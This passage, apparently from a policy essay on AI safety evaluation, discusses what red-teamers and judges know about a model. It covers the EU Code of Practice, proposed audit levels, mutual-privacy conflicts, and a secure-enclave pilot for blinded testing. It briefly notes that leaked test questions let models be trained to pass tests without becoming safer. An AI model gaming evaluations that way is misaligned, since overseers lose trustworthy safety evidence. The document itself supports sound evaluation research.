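Testers also get written instructions, which may describe the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, and the risks to concentrate on. Instructions for exploratory work are often open-ended, while those for more structured tests may set the topics and the threat model in advance. Two people testing for OpenAI could therefore start with very different inside knowledge, and readers would need to see the instructions to know how different.

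Earlier results can narrow what testers look for even if the testers never read them. OpenAI's staff generally choose the first testing priorities, because they have seen the existing results and know how the company developed the model. If those results showed nothing worrying about financial fraud, for example, staff might leave it off the list of priorities, and testers who follow the list won't test for it. Ahmad and colleagues want outside experts to broaden the list, but the experts need the time and freedom to do so.

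OpenAI's testers judge their own findings as well. They commonly record the prompt and reply, the type of harm, a risk rating, and notes on how they chose the rating. The notes could help a second judge, but the elements that Ahmad and colleagues list don't include what the tester had read about the safeguards. A biased rating can also affect later evaluations, because OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests. If an informed tester excuses a veiled threat as playfulness, a test based on that rating could pass the same threat in every later model.

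Charnock and colleagues report that outside organisations get inconsistent access, limited information that they often can't verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would leave little time for a naive stage, in which evaluators test without inside knowledge. OpenAI gave METR a bare attestation about its own results. This can't have biased METR's findings, which must already have existed, but it can't have helped METR look for problems either.

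Public reports only partly describe what testers knew. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 did disclose that testers compared two models with the names hidden. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-team exercises. Of the six exercises they studied, organisers had published examples of harmful outputs from only three and the full set of 38,961 attacks from only one.

Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for future exercises, covering the guardrails in place, the testers' instructions and access, and the team's possible biases and blind spots. The answers would reveal much of what the testers knew, but none of the questions cover who judged the outputs or what the judges knew.

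### What the European code requires

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

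The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, requires developers who sign to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must give the evaluators adequate access, time and information. The information includes the model's specification and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

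Charnock and colleagues interpret "appropriate" as three levels of access, ranging from prompts and minimal information to full access and comprehensive information. The word also seems to allow a developer to withhold the past results for the first five of the 20 days, or to give them to the people searching for failures but not to the judges.

Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the "access and other resources" it gave to its own evaluators and to outsiders. Elsewhere, the Code lists information alongside access, time and other resources, so the description should probably include the information evaluators were given. That is nearly a record of what evaluators knew, but the report doesn't have to state who knew it or when they learned it. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk,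 so the public may not see the description.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could ask blinded judges to reread them, but five is too few to reveal a subtle bias. If the original judge misjudged 2% of transcripts, a sample of five would have a 10% chance of including a mistake, while a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance. The Office is entitled to ask for more samples.

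The Code suggests blinding but doesn't require it. Evaluations must have "internal validity", meaning that their results are accurate for the setting tested. Developers can demonstrate this in many ways, one of which, according to the glossary, is to avoid bias in labelling "through blinding or reporting inter-annotator agreement". A developer could therefore report how often its judges agreed instead of blinding them. Agreement is a poor substitute for blinding, as the medical trials with two assessors showed, and judges who have all read the same briefing may agree partly because of it.

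### Auditing proposals and reporting advice

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on independent auditing of AI companies. In a paper led by its staff, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each giving more confidence than the last.

| Level | Length | What auditors would learn | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | An overview of the mitigations and a little other private information | $300,000–600,000 |
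| 2 | Months | Unredacted safety cases, some training data and test logs, past incidents, staff's own accounts | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | All models, the training data, any internal process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | As level 3, with several independent teams and inspections of hardware and sites | Several million dollars a year |

The recommended minimum for frontier AI is level 1, and the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies is level 2. Levels 3 and 4 still need research before anyone can carry them out.

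In this scheme, confidence rises with inside knowledge. That makes sense for some questions, since an auditor can't rule out a secret training run without seeing what the company's computers were doing. But when auditors judge ambiguous behaviour, such as possible deception, the most trusted would also be the most heavily briefed. From level 2 upwards, auditors would read the company's full argument that its system is safe.

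Brundage and colleagues reduce this risk by having level 2 auditors verify most or all of that argument and rely mainly on direct evidence. Liu and Gao's experiment with code auditors supports checking assurances this way. The auditors would also repeat some of the company's evaluations. They could score these before seeing the company's scores, which would add almost no work.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest protecting secrets with a "clean team", an arrangement borrowed from company mergers. The team sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict. An auditor could use the same arrangement to keep the developer's explanations from the people judging the results.

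*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), is part of a series by an international network of government institutes. It asks evaluators to report their purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Evaluators should also disclose the version and prompt of any AI model that judged the outputs, or the scoring instructions if people judged them. They should also report how far people checked the automated verdicts, which might reveal whether they rechecked only the unwelcome ones.

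These disclosures would show what the judges were supposed to do, but not what else they had heard about the system. ISED doesn't ask for blinded judging or for a record of what evaluators knew. It points readers to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a reporting template from CAISI.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot of NIST's own testing programme that tested seven applications from five organisations. NIST defines testers and assessors as different roles, and the assessors annotate the outputs. This provides one condition for blinding, because separate assessors can work without knowing what the testers know, although they may still know which application they are assessing.

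For its project *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI*, the US National Academy of Medicine plans to have experts rate answers about nutrition without telling them whether an AI model worked alone or drew on information from human experts. At least two people will rate each answer independently. Safety evaluators could rate finished transcripts the same way.

The rules for AI evaluators cover conflicts of interest more than inside knowledge of the system. The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and ISED wants conflicts disclosed. An evaluator could meet all three standards and still have read the designers' justifications for every failure.

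### Keeping secrets from each other

Developers and evaluators also withhold information to protect themselves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* sets out the conflict formally. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information that it requires from the other. With *M* for the developer (the model's owner) and *E* for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when

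*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

Developers and evaluators each need something that the other wants to keep secret. Developers protect the model's weights, which are expensive to produce, and details of its safeguards, which could help attackers. Evaluators protect their test questions and scoring methods, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass the test without making it safer. The paper argues that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's side.

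Solving this problem would still leave open what the judges should know. The paper reasonably argues that evaluators need background to interpret results. For example, GPT-4 once drew a unicorn in a language for technical diagrams, which looks less impressive if its training data contained many similar drawings. An evaluator needs to know about the data to decide whether the model was reasoning or imitating, but a judge can decide whether the picture shows a unicorn without knowing about it.

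### How the DeepMind pilot worked

Google DeepMind's pilot, which Isaac and colleagues announced in August 2026, addressed the privacy problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

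The model and the prompts were brought together in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory. The encryption key exists only while the enclave is running, so even the computer's owner can't read the contents. The chip also uses a secret built in at the factory to sign a short digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Anyone can compare this fingerprint with that of the software they expected.

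The general procedure has four steps:

1. One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, each with the code to run them. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, but those parts can use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
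4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

AVERI's staff then judged the outputs. OpenMined, which supplied the software, reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

The protection had gaps. Google could not easily remove all its proprietary code from the model's software, so AVERI agreed to run some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. A Google service also verified the chip's signature. The method assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturers will not work together against a user. Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, so this was a larger assumption for an evaluator than it would be with a neutral host.

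The pilot still addressed the real danger of leaked test questions. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. But the procedure did not hide the model's identity from AVERI's judges.

The arrangement may have reduced one source of bias by accident. Since Google DeepMind couldn't see the responses, it couldn't explain particular failures to the judges or contest only the verdicts it disliked. It also couldn't correct a judge's mistakes or fix a specific flaw unless the evaluator chose to share the transcript.

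### Hiding which model it is

The same equipment could hide a model's identity from the judges. Suppose a developer wants to compare last year's model, a new model without its mitigations, and the same new model with them.

1. The developer loads all three versions into the enclave.
2. A program that both sides have approved gives each version the same prompts. It removes names and dates from the replies, numbers them at random and shuffles them.
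3. The judges receive the numbered replies and send their verdicts back to the enclave.
4. Only then does the enclave reveal which version wrote each reply.

Each version would also need a permanent label. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* suggests an arbitrary code that identifies a version without revealing anything about it. The code is meant to stop a developer from submitting one model for testing and releasing another, but it would work equally well for blinded judges. The enclave could store a fingerprint of the weights beside each code so nobody could later swap the labels.

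Some of the evaluator's staff would still learn the model's identity, because they have to sign contracts and review the developer's code, so other people should do the judging. Even then, the judges might recognise the model from its writing style, which encryption can't disguise.

A trusted case manager with a simple shuffling program could do the same job without an enclave. An enclave is worth using when the two sides can't agree on a person to trust, or when the prompts are too sensitive to show the developer. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles. The pilot used a small model on a single processor, and the largest models would need many processors.

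### What evaluators should report

Most evaluators could record what they knew without any of this equipment. The record need not expose secrets, since a public report can state that testers had read the filter's design without describing it. ISED already recommends giving the public, trusted bodies and developers different levels of detail. In the EU, the record could go into the report developers send to the AI Office.

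Four entries would cover the essentials. The examples are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Who knew what | The searchers knew the filter's design and last year's findings. The judges knew only the written policy. One judge had also read a news story about the model. |
| When they learned it | The searchers read the filter's design on day 6, after freezing their first log. The judges read the policy after recording a first verdict. |
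| Who judged | Two outside reviewers who had taken no part in the search, and an AI judge whose full prompt is in the appendix. |
| Whether anyone checked the blinding | After each verdict, the reviewers guessed whether the mitigations were on. The blinding index was 0.12 with mitigations and 0.08 without. |
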